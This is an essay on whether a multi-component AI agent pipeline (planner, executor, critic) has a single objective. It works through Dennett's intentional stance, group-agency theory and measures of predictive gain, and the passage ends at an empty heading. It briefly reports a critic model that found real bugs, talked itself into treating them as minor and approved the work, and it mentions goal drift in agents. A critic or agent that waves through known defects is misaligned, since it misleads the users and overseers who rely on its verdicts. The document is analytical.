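# Ascribing a Single Objective to a Multi-Component AI Agent System

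## What a multi-component agent system is and what its objective would be

A multi-component AI agent system is a computer program that carries out tasks by combining several uses of a language model with ordinary code. In a common design, one part plans the work, another does it, and a third checks the result. Users and researchers tend to describe the whole system as having one aim, as when someone says a coding agent "is trying to fix the bug". This description often works well enough that nobody asks where the aim is, though it may not be in any of the parts.

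### From one model call to a loop

A call is a single use of a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Software first converts the incoming text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are integers that index the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. Very little else happens inside a call, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model does not open files or run commands on the user's machine, but it can output a request in an agreed format for a tool, such as a command that lists a directory.

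The surrounding code, called the harness or scaffold, assembles the prompt, runs the command the model requested, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request because the model keeps nothing from the previous call. When the conversation grows too long, the harness substitutes a shorter version. Any aim that persists between calls must therefore persist in text the code has kept or in tendencies the model acquired in training. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool request. That message may be an answer or a question for the user. Stopping depends on the form of the output, not on whether the software now works.

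A component is a part of a system with its own inputs and outputs. It can be a single call or a loop like the one in Codex. A pipeline is a set of components plus fixed code that passes the output of one to another. In a planner-executor-critic pipeline, the planner reads the task and writes a plan, and the executor carries it out with tools. The critic reviews the work and either approves it, which ends the loop, or returns it with comments, which go into the prompt for the next round. If the critic never approves the work, the loop stops after a set number of rounds.

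*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) puts the planning and acting part of such a loop into symbols. At round t the system holds a context I(t), made up of the user's query, the evidence so far and the history. From this the planner produces an intermediate goal g(t) and an action a(t). The action yields evidence e(t), and an aggregation rule D gives the next context:

I(t+1) = D(I(t), (g(t), a(t)), e(t))

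The planner writes a new goal in each round that applies only to that round, but the system as a whole has a mapping from the query to a final answer.

A component's standing instructions can differ greatly from the user's task. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of models on five benchmarks and includes the prompts. The planner must write a plan so complete that the executor has no judgment calls left to make, and must not do the task itself. The executor must follow the plan step by step, try another tool when one fails, and finish with an answer that a grader can verify. The critic reads the plan before the executor starts and checks that it covers the request, names usable tools and does not depend on results that no earlier step produces. The critic approves by default and sends the plan back only for a concrete defect, at most twice.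 The researchers chose that default because language models that try to correct themselves tend to flag problems that are not there.

### A system that builds applications

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a pipeline that builds whole applications. The planner expands one to four sentences from the user into a product specification. It is told to be ambitious about scope and to leave out fine technical detail, because an early mistake in that detail would carry through to all the later work. Before any coding starts, the executor and critic exchange files until they agree on what will count as done. The executor then writes the application one feature at a time. The critic operates the running program through a browser, as a user would, and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The round fails if any grade is below its threshold.

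Rajasekaran asked the pipeline, in one sentence, to build a tool for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviors for the game's entities and a playable test mode. The planner turned this into sixteen features over ten rounds of work, and the critic's checklist for the third round alone had 27 items. A single agent on the same model, given the same sentence, produced a program whose games did not respond to input. Rajasekaran could play the pipeline's game, but it cost more than twenty times as much to produce. The critic's prompt also needed several rewrites, because in early runs the critic found real bugs, then reasoned that they were not a big deal and approved the work.

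Cursor, which makes a coding tool, arrived at a similar division of labor for runs with hundreds of agents. Planners create tasks, workers execute them, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete (Willison, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

A model, rather than a person, may write the code that joins the parts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that hand-written roles would give way to models that spawn and coordinate other instances as a task requires. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now does something similar by writing a script that directs many subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* notes that the user can rerun the script afterwards. The result is still a pipeline, but its structure reflects a model's choices as well as a designer's, which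 makes it harder to infer an objective from how the parts are connected.

### Three senses of "objective"

The question of what the game-making pipeline was for has more than one defensible answer. Its assigned objective is what the user or designer told the system to achieve, which here is the sentence about a game maker. A component objective belongs to one part and may come from that part's prompt, its training, or simply the best description of what it does. An attributed objective is the aim an observer ascribes to the whole system to predict its behavior.

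In Rajasekaran's run, the user's sentence did not mention AI, but the planner had a standing instruction to look for places to add AI features, so the finished application let its users generate parts of a game by prompting. Someone who saw only the requests and the finished programs, over many runs, might well conclude that the system aims to put AI into everything it builds. That conclusion would predict the next program fairly well, but it would be false as an account of what the user requested. The apparent aim would come from one instruction to one component.

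A gap can also arise because no component can detect what the user cares about. Rajasekaran later had the pipeline build a music production program. The critic noticed that the recording button didn't capture microphone input. But Claude cannot hear, so its feedback on musical taste was less useful. The assigned objective presumably included helping people make music they like, and the loop could select for that only weakly.

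According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, one current Anthropic product has the user state the objective twice, once as a description of the deliverable and once as a rubric, a list of criteria that a separate grader uses to score it. Work continues until the grader finds the rubric satisfied or the rounds run out (three by default, twenty at most). If the description and the rubric contradict each other, the evaluation can end with the result "failed". A rubric that leaves out something the user wanted is a harder case, because the session could end as "satisfied" without meeting the assigned objective.

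### Where the parts of agency sit

*Decomposing Agency* (2024), by Owen Cotton-Barratt (writing as owencb), splits agency into four features, which helps to locate these mismatches. Someone who would like a cup of tea has a goal. Their hands and legs give them implementation capacity, the ability to act in the world. Knowing where the kettle is counts as situational awareness, and working out that the next step is to go downstairs takes planning capacity. A person has all four features, but they can also be divided among different people or structures. A company's goal of maximizing shareholder value is part of its legal form, while its board of directors supplies the plans. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient in a coma tries to act on the patient's wishes.

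In a planner-executor-critic pipeline, planning capacity sits mostly in the planner and implementation capacity mostly in the executor. Situational awareness is spread across all three, since the planner receives the request, the executor receives the error messages, and a critic like Rajasekaran's observes the running program. The goal is harder to locate because agents built from language models usually receive their goals as written text, and a pipeline can contain several such texts: the user's request, the planner's specification, and the critic's grading rule. Under Cotton-Barratt's division, an observer looks for the goal separately from the planning, but the division doesn't specify which text to choose when they conflict.

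The same post argues that a system could supply useful plans toward a user's goals without having any goals of its own. It concedes that this may be hard in practice because developers who build a strong general planner might accidentally make it somewhat goal-directed. The four features also overlap in some cases. For example, a planner that chooses which files to read first relies on some view of what the information is for.

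### The repair pipeline

An invented example makes the alternatives small enough to calculate. A repair pipeline receives a bug report about a program. Its planner proposes a code change, its executor makes the change, and its critic runs the program's tests and then approves the work or returns it. An observer could ascribe any of these objectives to the pipeline:

- **W**: the software works.
- **T**: the tests pass.
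- **C**: the critic approves.

Suppose an invoicing program leaves the last item off every total, causing one test to fail. The planner has an 80% chance of proposing a correction to the loop that adds up the items and a 20% chance of proposing a change to the rounding rule, which does not help. The executor makes whichever change it receives. The critic approves the correct repair 95% of the time. It also approves the useless one 5% of the time, because it occasionally accepts a failed test.

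A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Each component has a policy, and together with the joining code these fix a policy for the whole. Write h for everything the pipeline has observed, P(p | h) for the chance that the planner proposes plan p, E(d | p, h) for the chance that the executor turns p into change d, and K(d, h) for the chance that the critic approves d. The chance that the first round releases d is then

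K(d, h) × Σₚ P(p | h) E(d | p, h)

where the sum runs over all plans. For the correct repair this gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and for the useless one 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. In the remaining 23% of cases the critic returns the work. If the odds stay the same every round and the loop runs until approval, correct repairs make up 0.76/0.77 of all releases, or about 98.7%.

The planner alone gets this right only 80% of the time. The whole system is much more selective than its planner, which is probably a large part of why people describe such systems as having a single aim. But the calculation needed only the components' probabilities and the rule that combines them, not an objective for the pipeline.

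To ascribe an objective is to add something to the policy. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, an ideally rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. W, T and C each become a utility function if an outcome scores 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. For a single round, the expected utilities are:

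| Objective | Correct the loop | Change the rounding |
|---|---|---|
| W: the software works | 1 | 0 |
| T: the tests pass | 1 | 0 |
| C: the critic approves | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Correcting the loop is the right action under all three objectives, whether the system aims for working software, passing tests or approval. Even a thousand ordinary bug reports like this one wouldn't help the observer choose among them. The observer would need a task where the three objectives call for different actions.

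The observer can also intervene, which means deliberately changing a component or the environment to see how behavior responds. For example, replacing the critic with one that approves everything lowers the share of correct repairs among the pipeline's releases from 98.7% to 80%.

Engineers intervene on real systems in much this way. Rajasekaran first cut the application builder back all at once, could not tell which components had mattered, and switched to removing them one at a time. Without the planner, the executor built directly from the raw request and produced applications with fewer features. Jiang and colleagues changed which model filled which role. On a benchmark of open-ended tool use, their best combination used GLM-5.1 as planner, GPT-5.4 as critic and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor, and solved 83.8% of the tasks. Swapping the planner and critic models reduced this to 75.3%.

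They also measured how much each role contributes in teams with only a planner and an executor. They upgraded one role at a time from a small model to a larger one of the same family, and averaged each upgrade's effect over the two possible orders. On clinical tasks, the planner upgrade added 29 percentage points and the executor upgrade added 3. On questions about financial documents, the executor upgrade added 34.3 points, while the planner upgrade lowered the score by 5.7. So no single component's quality can serve as a measure of the team's quality across tasks. These results don't show whether any of the changes altered what a team was aiming at, since a system can get better or worse at the same job.

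Three objectives fit the repair pipeline's policy equally well on ordinary tasks. An observer who picks one of them can ask whether it will still predict what the pipeline does on a new kind of task or with a different critic, and whether there is any fact about which objective is right. Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They might predict the pipeline well for years using W. But if C would have worked just as well over those years, we could not tell from this success which of the two objectives the pipeline had, or whether it had either.

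## The intentional stance and where the system ends

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* using the example of a chess-playing computer, a simpler machine than the repair pipeline. The computer's opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways, which Dennett called stances.

From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's moves from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the hardware, assumes that every part works as designed, and follows the program's instructions to see which move they produce. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as a routine that generates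 strategies. These predictions fail when something malfunctions.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expecting the program to make it. This assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a weakness in the program can defeat the prediction even when every part works. The stance doesn't usually identify a single move, but it still rules out most of what could happen. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen sensible ones.

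*True Believers* turns this into a procedure. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. It ought to believe, roughly, all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. In the faulty-invoice example, an observer might suppose that the repair pipeline believes the test is failing, since the critic has just run it, and wants the software to work. The observer would then expect the pipeline to change the code that adds up the items.

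If the pipeline changes the rounding rule instead, the observer can say it must have believed rounding was the cause. Dennett noticed in 1971 that when people's predictions about each other fail, they revise the beliefs or goals they attributed before they question the other person's rationality. This is reasonable up to a point, but it lets a determined observer keep almost any attributed objective by inventing a suitable false belief.

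The procedure also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. It even seems to predict that a lectern will stay put, if we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett disqualified the lectern because he already knew it would not move and had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often yields predictions that no other practical method can.

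### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say what such predictions depend on. His example was a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones to form five dark bars, and random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture as a bit map, which gives the color of every dot, takes 900 bits. An alternative is to send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. If there are ten such dots, each takes about 10 bits to identify, so the list takes about 100 bits and the rule adds a little more. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

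The last part of that definition matters when the noise is heavy. One of Dennett's pictures has 25% noise. If that means 225 wrong dots, a list of them at 10 bits each would be more than twice as long as the bit map, although the bars are still easy to see. A better code would use the fact that a dot follows the rule three times out of four, and would need only about 730 bits. So the pattern is real, but an observer with an inefficient code would miss it.

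Dennett then moved to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of the shapes that move around this grid. An observer could predict its behavior perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognized it as a chess player could instead work out White's best move and predict that the computer will play it, which takes far less work but is sometimes wrong.

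The repair pipeline has a pattern in this sense. Of 1,000 repairs it has released for the invoicing bug, about 13 are useless, and recording which ones takes around 100 bits with an efficient encoding. The same record takes about 720 bits for useless proposals among 1,000 from the planner, and about 290 for mistaken verdicts among 1,000 from the critic. The whole is therefore more regular than its planner or its critic, and "it releases repairs that work" is a good summary of it. However, "it releases repairs that pass the tests" has the same exceptions and takes the same number of bits. "It releases what the critic approves" has no exceptions, but only because the pipeline's code releases nothing else, which makes it a bit like the prediction about the lectern.

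Dennett accepted that some ties between interpretations might never break. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts most of what she does and dismisses different failures as noise, and they sometimes disagree about something momentous. Dennett held that if neither can find a way to improve by studying the other's successes, both patterns are real and nothing deeper settles which beliefs she has. He didn't extend this to interpretations that survive only through absurd additions, such as the claim that someone mistook bullets for chocolates in foil. Applied to W, T and C, his view implies that if all three kept predicting equally well on every task and after every change to the pipeline, there would be no further fact about which objective the pipeline had. In most real ties, some task or change would probably separate the candidates.

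### From the parts to the whole

These ideas support an argument for ascribing an objective to an entire pipeline:

1. If treating a system as a rational agent with a certain objective predicts its behavior well, and better than other practical methods do, that success justifies ascribing the objective to it.
2. An objective can predict the behavior of a whole without predicting the behavior of any of its parts.
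3. So a whole can have an objective that none of its parts has.

In 1971, Dennett claimed only that people can explain and predict a chess computer's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he set aside whether it really has them. In 1981, he claimed that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of a system's behavior, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it. The 1971 claim supports talking as if the pipeline had an objective, but only the 1981 claim supports the conclusion that it has one.

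That stronger version is hard to apply to very simple systems, as Dennett himself explained. A thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so nothing in the mechanism makes its states about heat. Their content becomes more definite as the device gains more ways of detecting temperature and acting on it, until it would work in hardly any other setting. The repair pipeline is closer to the plain thermostat. If its critic relies only on a pass or a fail from a test program, it would behave the same way with a test of something else. "The software works" is then a generous reading of the pipeline's objective. Rajasekaran's critic supports that reading better because it uses the running application, which gives it more ways to detect whether the software works.

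Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further condition, which he calls unity. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide some" does. A thermostat would fail this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does. A pipeline that repaired faults by editing code, changing settings or restoring an old version would do better, since it is hard to state what those actions share without mentioning repair.

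The premise about wholes and parts is easier to defend. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) argue in *Hybrid collective intentionality* that the attitudes of a group's members do not by themselves determine the group's attitudes. In one of their cases, taken from Brian Epstein, shareholders have votes in proportion to their holdings, so a transfer of shares can change the group's decision even if nobody's opinion changes. Similarly, changing the code that joins a pipeline's components can change what the pipeline does even if the components stay the same.

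Dennett warned against assuming that order in behavior must come from matching order inside. He made a picture much like the dark bars by starting with a blurry one, repeatedly placing a narrow window on it at random, and changing all three dots in the window to the majority color. This produced sharp edges, although no step drew an edge.

Something similar could happen in a pipeline. Suppose a critic mistakenly objects to 1% of lines, whatever they contain, and sends back a change if it objects to any line. It will approve a 10-line change about 90% of the time and a 200-line change about 13% of the time. If the planner proposes the two sizes equally often and the loop runs until approval, about 87% of the released changes will be 10-line changes. An observer could predict the releases fairly well by assuming that the pipeline prefers small changes, though nobody asked for that and no component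 has an instruction about size.

But this pattern is not yet an objective. An agent that wanted small changes would split a large change in two or look for a shorter way to write it. This pipeline would do neither, and its planner would go on proposing 200-line changes half the time. The pattern is real in Dennett's sense and belongs to the whole system, but ascribing a preference for small changes to the system predicts little beyond the statistic that suggested the preference. For the argument to succeed, the objective has to predict a broad range of the system's behavior, including how it gets around obstacles. An objective that no component has may well be able to do this, but a selection effect like this one is not enough to show it.

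### A fleet of vehicles and Pettit's test

Horn, Hallin and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems*, defend something close to this argument for a real fleet of unmanned underwater vehicles at the University of Idaho. The vehicles work together on missions such as finding mines or analyzing a ship's magnetic signature. They tell each other their identity, role and current task in 13-bit messages, using a purpose-built language called AUVish. A vehicle can also ask permission to broadcast a longer message, such as one about the location of a possible mine. When a message goes missing, the vehicle that expected it can work out what it probably contained and carry on.

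Horn and colleagues argue that the vehicles take the intentional stance toward each other, because each has to distinguish the facts from what the sender of a message believes. They also argue that human observers have no practical alternative. The physics is intractable, and the design stance "collapses" into the intentional one because the designers conceived of the vehicles as agents with beliefs and goals. For the fleet as a whole, they draw on earlier work by Ray and colleagues, who point out that the vehicles can map an area only by cooperating and exchanging information. Ray and colleagues conclude that the fleet itself makes the map, and that this is more than the sum of what the vehicles do.

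One objection is that a part of an agent cannot be an agent, just as a person's left hand cannot have opinions. Horn and colleagues reply that the immune system seems to act on information and toward a goal, even though it is part of a person who may know nothing about it. This reply seems right. An observer can ascribe one objective to a critic and another to the pipeline that contains it without contradiction.

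The claim about the design stance is weaker. The designers may have thought in terms of beliefs and goals, but they produced a program, and someone who has the program can follow how a message changes a vehicle's course without asking what the vehicle believes. Predicting the course this way might be slower or less accurate, but we can't settle that from the designers' vocabulary. The map example is also too limited. The vehicles work toward a common mission goal, so the fleet's objective may simply be one that all its members share, which is a much easier case than an objective that belongs only to the whole.

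Philip Pettit, who developed an influential theory of group agents with Christian List, sets a stricter standard. His chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) distinguishes evidence of agency in how a system interacts with its impersonal environment from evidence in how it interacts with other persons. Both kinds can bear on whether a human being is an agent. For a group, Pettit argues, only interpersonal evidence can establish agency in practice, and all the group agents that people recognize can make contracts and commitments. He regards such groups as agents in their own right, not as fictions.

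Behavior alone is not a reliable guide to whether a group has an objective of its own. A group acts only through members with their own aims, and those aims, plus the rules for combining them, often predict the same acts. Someone who watches a company cut its prices can't easily tell a corporate strategy from several managers each protecting a bonus. The repair pipeline raises the same doubt, since its components and loop already explain its releases.

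Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorizing a voice, constructing a voice and a capacity for commitment. An engineer could also check a pipeline for the last of these. Suppose a user asks the repair pipeline never to touch the rounding rule, and it agrees. A single model call wrote that reply. Whether the pipeline keeps this promise depends on whether the code passes it to the planner with the next bug report, and on whether the critic sends back plans that break it. If neither happens, the promise came from one component and not from the system as a whole.

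Pettit's standard makes sense for deciding whether to enter an agreement with something, but it is too strict for prediction. The chess computer of 1971 could not make promises, yet its opponents were still wise to assume that it was trying to checkmate them.

### When someone can read the code

In a pipeline, unlike in most human groups, someone can read the exact rules that join the parts. Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when a system's design is probably good and predicting from the design or the physics is impractical. For the joining code, predicting from the design is often easy. Suppose the repair loop allows three rounds and has no step for consulting the user. If each repair has a 23% chance of being returned, about 1.2% of bug reports will end without an approved repair. An observer who reasons only from "it wants the software to work" would expect a fourth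 attempt or a request for help, neither of which the code allows.

According to a footnote in *Real Patterns*, predictions from the physical stance override those from the design stance, which override those from the intentional stance. However, each step from the intentional stance toward the physical one requires more calculation and makes the prediction harder to apply to other systems.

Reading the joining code, however, shows only which component runs next and what text it receives. What the planner then writes depends on a model whose computation no engineer can follow step by step. So a forecaster will usually mix stances, using the design stance for the code and the intentional stance for the model calls. For example, the critic is prompted to find defects, so it will probably look for some. This mixture ascribes objectives only to components. An objective for the whole system has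 to improve on this mixture, which is much harder than improving on the circuit-level physics that Horn and colleagues dismissed.

Ascribing an objective to the whole system can still help when many different routes lead to the same result. Dennett imagined Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from particle physics as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, an engineer who traces every call in a thousand repairs may not notice that a different planner would have led to much the same releases. In the repair pipeline, if the planner's rate of correct proposals falls from 80% to 50%, correct repairs still make up 95% of releases. "It is after working software" suggests that kind of stability, although the stability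 comes from the critic.

Ascribing a single objective to the system is also useful to people who can't see the code, which includes most users. And when a model writes the code that connects the components for each task, as Claude Code now can, there is no design to read until the run has started. Dennett thought that one person could switch stances depending on their role, treating a chess computer as an opponent while playing it, as a design while improving it and as a physical object while repairing it.

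### Where to draw the boundary

The discussion so far has treated the repair pipeline's boundary as fixed, but the pipeline's apparent objective depends on which components count as part of the system. If the critic is included, the system turns bug reports into repairs and seems to seek passing tests. Without the critic, the system is a planner and an executor that seem to seek the critic's approval, because they submit work to it and revise the work until it accepts.

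Replacing the critic distinguishes these descriptions. Suppose the planner now responds to the critic's comments, which name the change the critic favors, by proposing that change 90% of the time in the next round. With the original critic, the planner and executor get approval within two rounds on 97% of bug reports, and 99% of the releases work. The replacement critic has the opposite standard, approving the useless change to the rounding rule 95% of the time and the correct repair 5% of the time. With this critic, the planner and executor still get approval within two rounds on 89% of reports, but only 5% of the releases work.

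If the critic is part of the system, the engineer has built a different system, which explains why its objective seems different. If the critic is part of the environment, the system is unchanged, and "it seeks approval" predicts both results. Which boundary is more useful depends on what is likely to change. If a company always ships the same critic, describing its product as aiming to pass tests will seldom give wrong predictions. If customers write their own grading criteria, as Anthropic's users can with a rubric, it is safer to predict that the product will work toward whatever the grader accepts.

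Human organizations have this problem too. Brouwer and colleagues discuss another of Epstein's cases, the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transport Authority, which can make decisions about subway fares only after its parliamentarian, who is not a member, has gavelled it into session. Brouwer and colleagues prefer to accept that outsiders can help determine a group's attitudes. If everyone who made this kind of difference counted as a member, the organization would lose the power to decide who sits on its own board. A pipeline's code, which releases a repair only after approval, plays much the same role as the gavel.

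In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize the point. Writing about reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns to make decisions that achieve a goal, they argue that a system has or lacks agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that an observer has to bring. They start from an account of agency with four conditions, due largely to Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each condition requires such a commitment.

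*Individuality* requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. An observer might count a stick as part of the person using it, depending on the activity. In a learning program, the boundary could include an entire neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. This choice can change important results, such as which policy is best.

*Source of action* requires that the system's behavior originate in the system. A bird flapping its wings meets this requirement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models and noted that its results depend on which variables the model contains. If a model of the repair pipeline has one variable for the bug report and another for the repair, the repair seems to originate in the pipeline. If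 the model also has variables for the plan and the verdict, the executor looks more like the wall, because it makes whatever change it is given.

*Normativity* requires a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Any behavior fits some goal, so an observer needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as Dennett's test of usefulness.

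*Adaptivity* requires that the system adapt its outputs to its inputs. A fixed rule that assigns an action to every situation adapts if a change of action is enough, but not if the rule itself must change. The same applies to the planner when it revises a plan after the critic's comments, because the plan changes but the underlying model doesn't.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. The word is fair if it means that the system doesn't determine the choice, but it would be misleading if it suggested that all attributions are equally good. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of the thesis to future work.

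Choosing the boundary of a pipeline is similar to choosing what to measure speed against. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Neither is arbitrary once the reference point is stated, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. The formula for the chance that the repair pipeline releases a change starts from the behavior of the planner and executor and multiplies in the critic, so it converts a description with the critic outside the system into one with the critic inside. Two observers who disagree about whether "the system" seeks approval or seeks passing tests may agree about every probability. If so, they can end the dispute by saying where each has drawn the boundary.

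The commitment about goals is harder to treat this way. If one observer accepts any goal that fits and another accepts only goals that improve prediction, no formula converts one verdict into the other, because the observers disagree about what having an objective means. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, without endorsing it. That principle would at least rule out many frames. For example, treating one company's planner and another company's critic as a single agent would not improve any prediction if the two never communicate.

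Prediction does depend on the observer, since people differ in what they can already predict. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for readers interested in AI safety, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and that the objective fact is how well the stance models the system from a given observer's point of view. This goes further than Dennett wanted. In *True Believers*, he discouraged readers from concluding that something could be a believer for one person but not for a cleverer one. He wrote that anyone is free to take the stance or not, but that its success or failure is perfectly objective.

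For a pipeline, the two positions are compatible if whoever attributes the objective also states what the observer could see. A user sees only the bug reports and the repairs, while an engineer also sees the plans, the verdicts and the code. Attributing the same objective could therefore greatly improve the user's predictions but barely improve the engineer's.

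## Measuring how much an attributed objective improves prediction

If the same attribution can help a user a great deal and an engineer hardly at all, any measure of its value needs a specified baseline. A more basic reason to use a baseline is that some objective can be found to fit any behavior.

### Objectives that fit everything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point to argue against the idea that very intelligent systems must pursue goals because they must maximize expected utility. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his premises as the claims that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. So maximizing a utility function does not make a system's behavior goal-directed.

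For any policy, it is easy to write a function that the policy maximizes. The function can assign 1 to the action the policy takes after each possible history and 0 to every other action, so the policy earns the highest possible score at every step. This works as well for a robot that only twitches as for a chess program. A constant function is even simpler. If every outcome scores 5, no action is better than any other, so the repair pipeline maximizes the function whatever it does.

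Neither function helps an observer predict what the pipeline will do next, because the constant function is consistent with any action and the tailor-made function requires knowing the policy already. The tailor-made function does give perfect predictions, but the observer needs the whole policy to write the function down, much as the bit map of Dennett's picture had to list every dot.

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* ties goals to behavior in new circumstances. It compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically, one by searching for the best move and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table gives terrible moves. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore predicts the searching program's moves under both sets of rules, but the table's moves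 only under the old ones. No measure of behavior under the old rules alone can distinguish the two programs.

An observer can score each prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. A forecaster who gave the event a 50% chance scores −0.69, one who gave it 90% scores −0.11, and one who gave it 100% scores 0. These scores are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Predictive gain is the average score with the attributed objective minus the average score of the baseline. A constant utility function has zero predictive gain over a baseline of random guessing.

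### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take a rival description of the same behavior as their baseline. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps what a system has received and done so far directly to what it does next. To describe the system as an agent, an observer instead names a utility function and an environment, and expects the actions that do best in that environment. Any system fits under either heading, so they ask which description makes the observed behavior more probable:

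1. List the possible devices, give each a prior weight, and average the probabilities they assign to the observed actions. The result is M_d.
2. List the possible goals. For each one, work out the best actions at every step, and assume that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.
3. Average over the goals and over all values of ε, so that a clumsy agent still counts as an agent. The result is M_g.
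4. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule, which gives P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Their test case is a small maze with four colored balloons, through which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. They model the triangle either as an agent that wants one of the balloons or as a device that reacts only to its last move and to what is directly ahead, which can be a wall, an empty cell or any of the four balloons. The device can face 24 situations, which allows more than 10¹⁴ possible rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability in nats, so a lower number means a better explanation.

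| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes a slow route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds favor a device by more than 200 million to one for the circling triangle, and an agent by more than 900 to one for the straight path. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still strongly favor an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach without aiming for it.

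On the random path, the posterior gives the device description a 92% chance, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The odds compare the two explanations only with each other, so an observer who reports just the odds could make a poor explanation look well supported.

On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns toward the green one before reaching the first. With a fixed goal, the agent description scores 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change at step t with prior probability 1/(t+1), and the agent score improves to 30.3. Each switch carries a penalty. Without it, an observer could invent a new goal for every move, which would amount to using the tailor-made utility function again.

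Language-model agents probably need some allowance of this kind. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their standing instructions and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree.

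A purely reactive mechanism may still be better described as an agent than as a device. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can pick strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. How much shorter the agent description is depends on the observer's computing power. If the observer has unlimited time, a device description can include a program that works out the best action for any goal, so the agent description is shorter by at most the length of that program.

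The same formulas apply to the repair pipeline. Suppose its planner and executor have handled 100 bug reports, each with two possible changes, A and B, and have submitted the right one 90 times. If all the reports concern one bug, the agent and device descriptions both score 35.1, because "it aims at working software" and "it makes change A" predict the same thing. If the reports instead cover twenty kinds of bug, with five reports each and the ten mistakes in ten different kinds, the agent description still scores 35.1. The device description now needs a separate reaction for each kind of bug and scores 51.9, so the odds favor an agent by about 20 million to one.

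Those odds assume an observer who can work out which change is right but can't see the critic's comments. An engineer who can see which change the critic favors needs only two reactions, one for A and one for B. If the critic always favors the right change, and the right changes and the mistakes are each split equally between A and B, this simpler device scores 37.0. The odds in favor of an agent then fall below seven to one, although the pipeline's behavior is the same.

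### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

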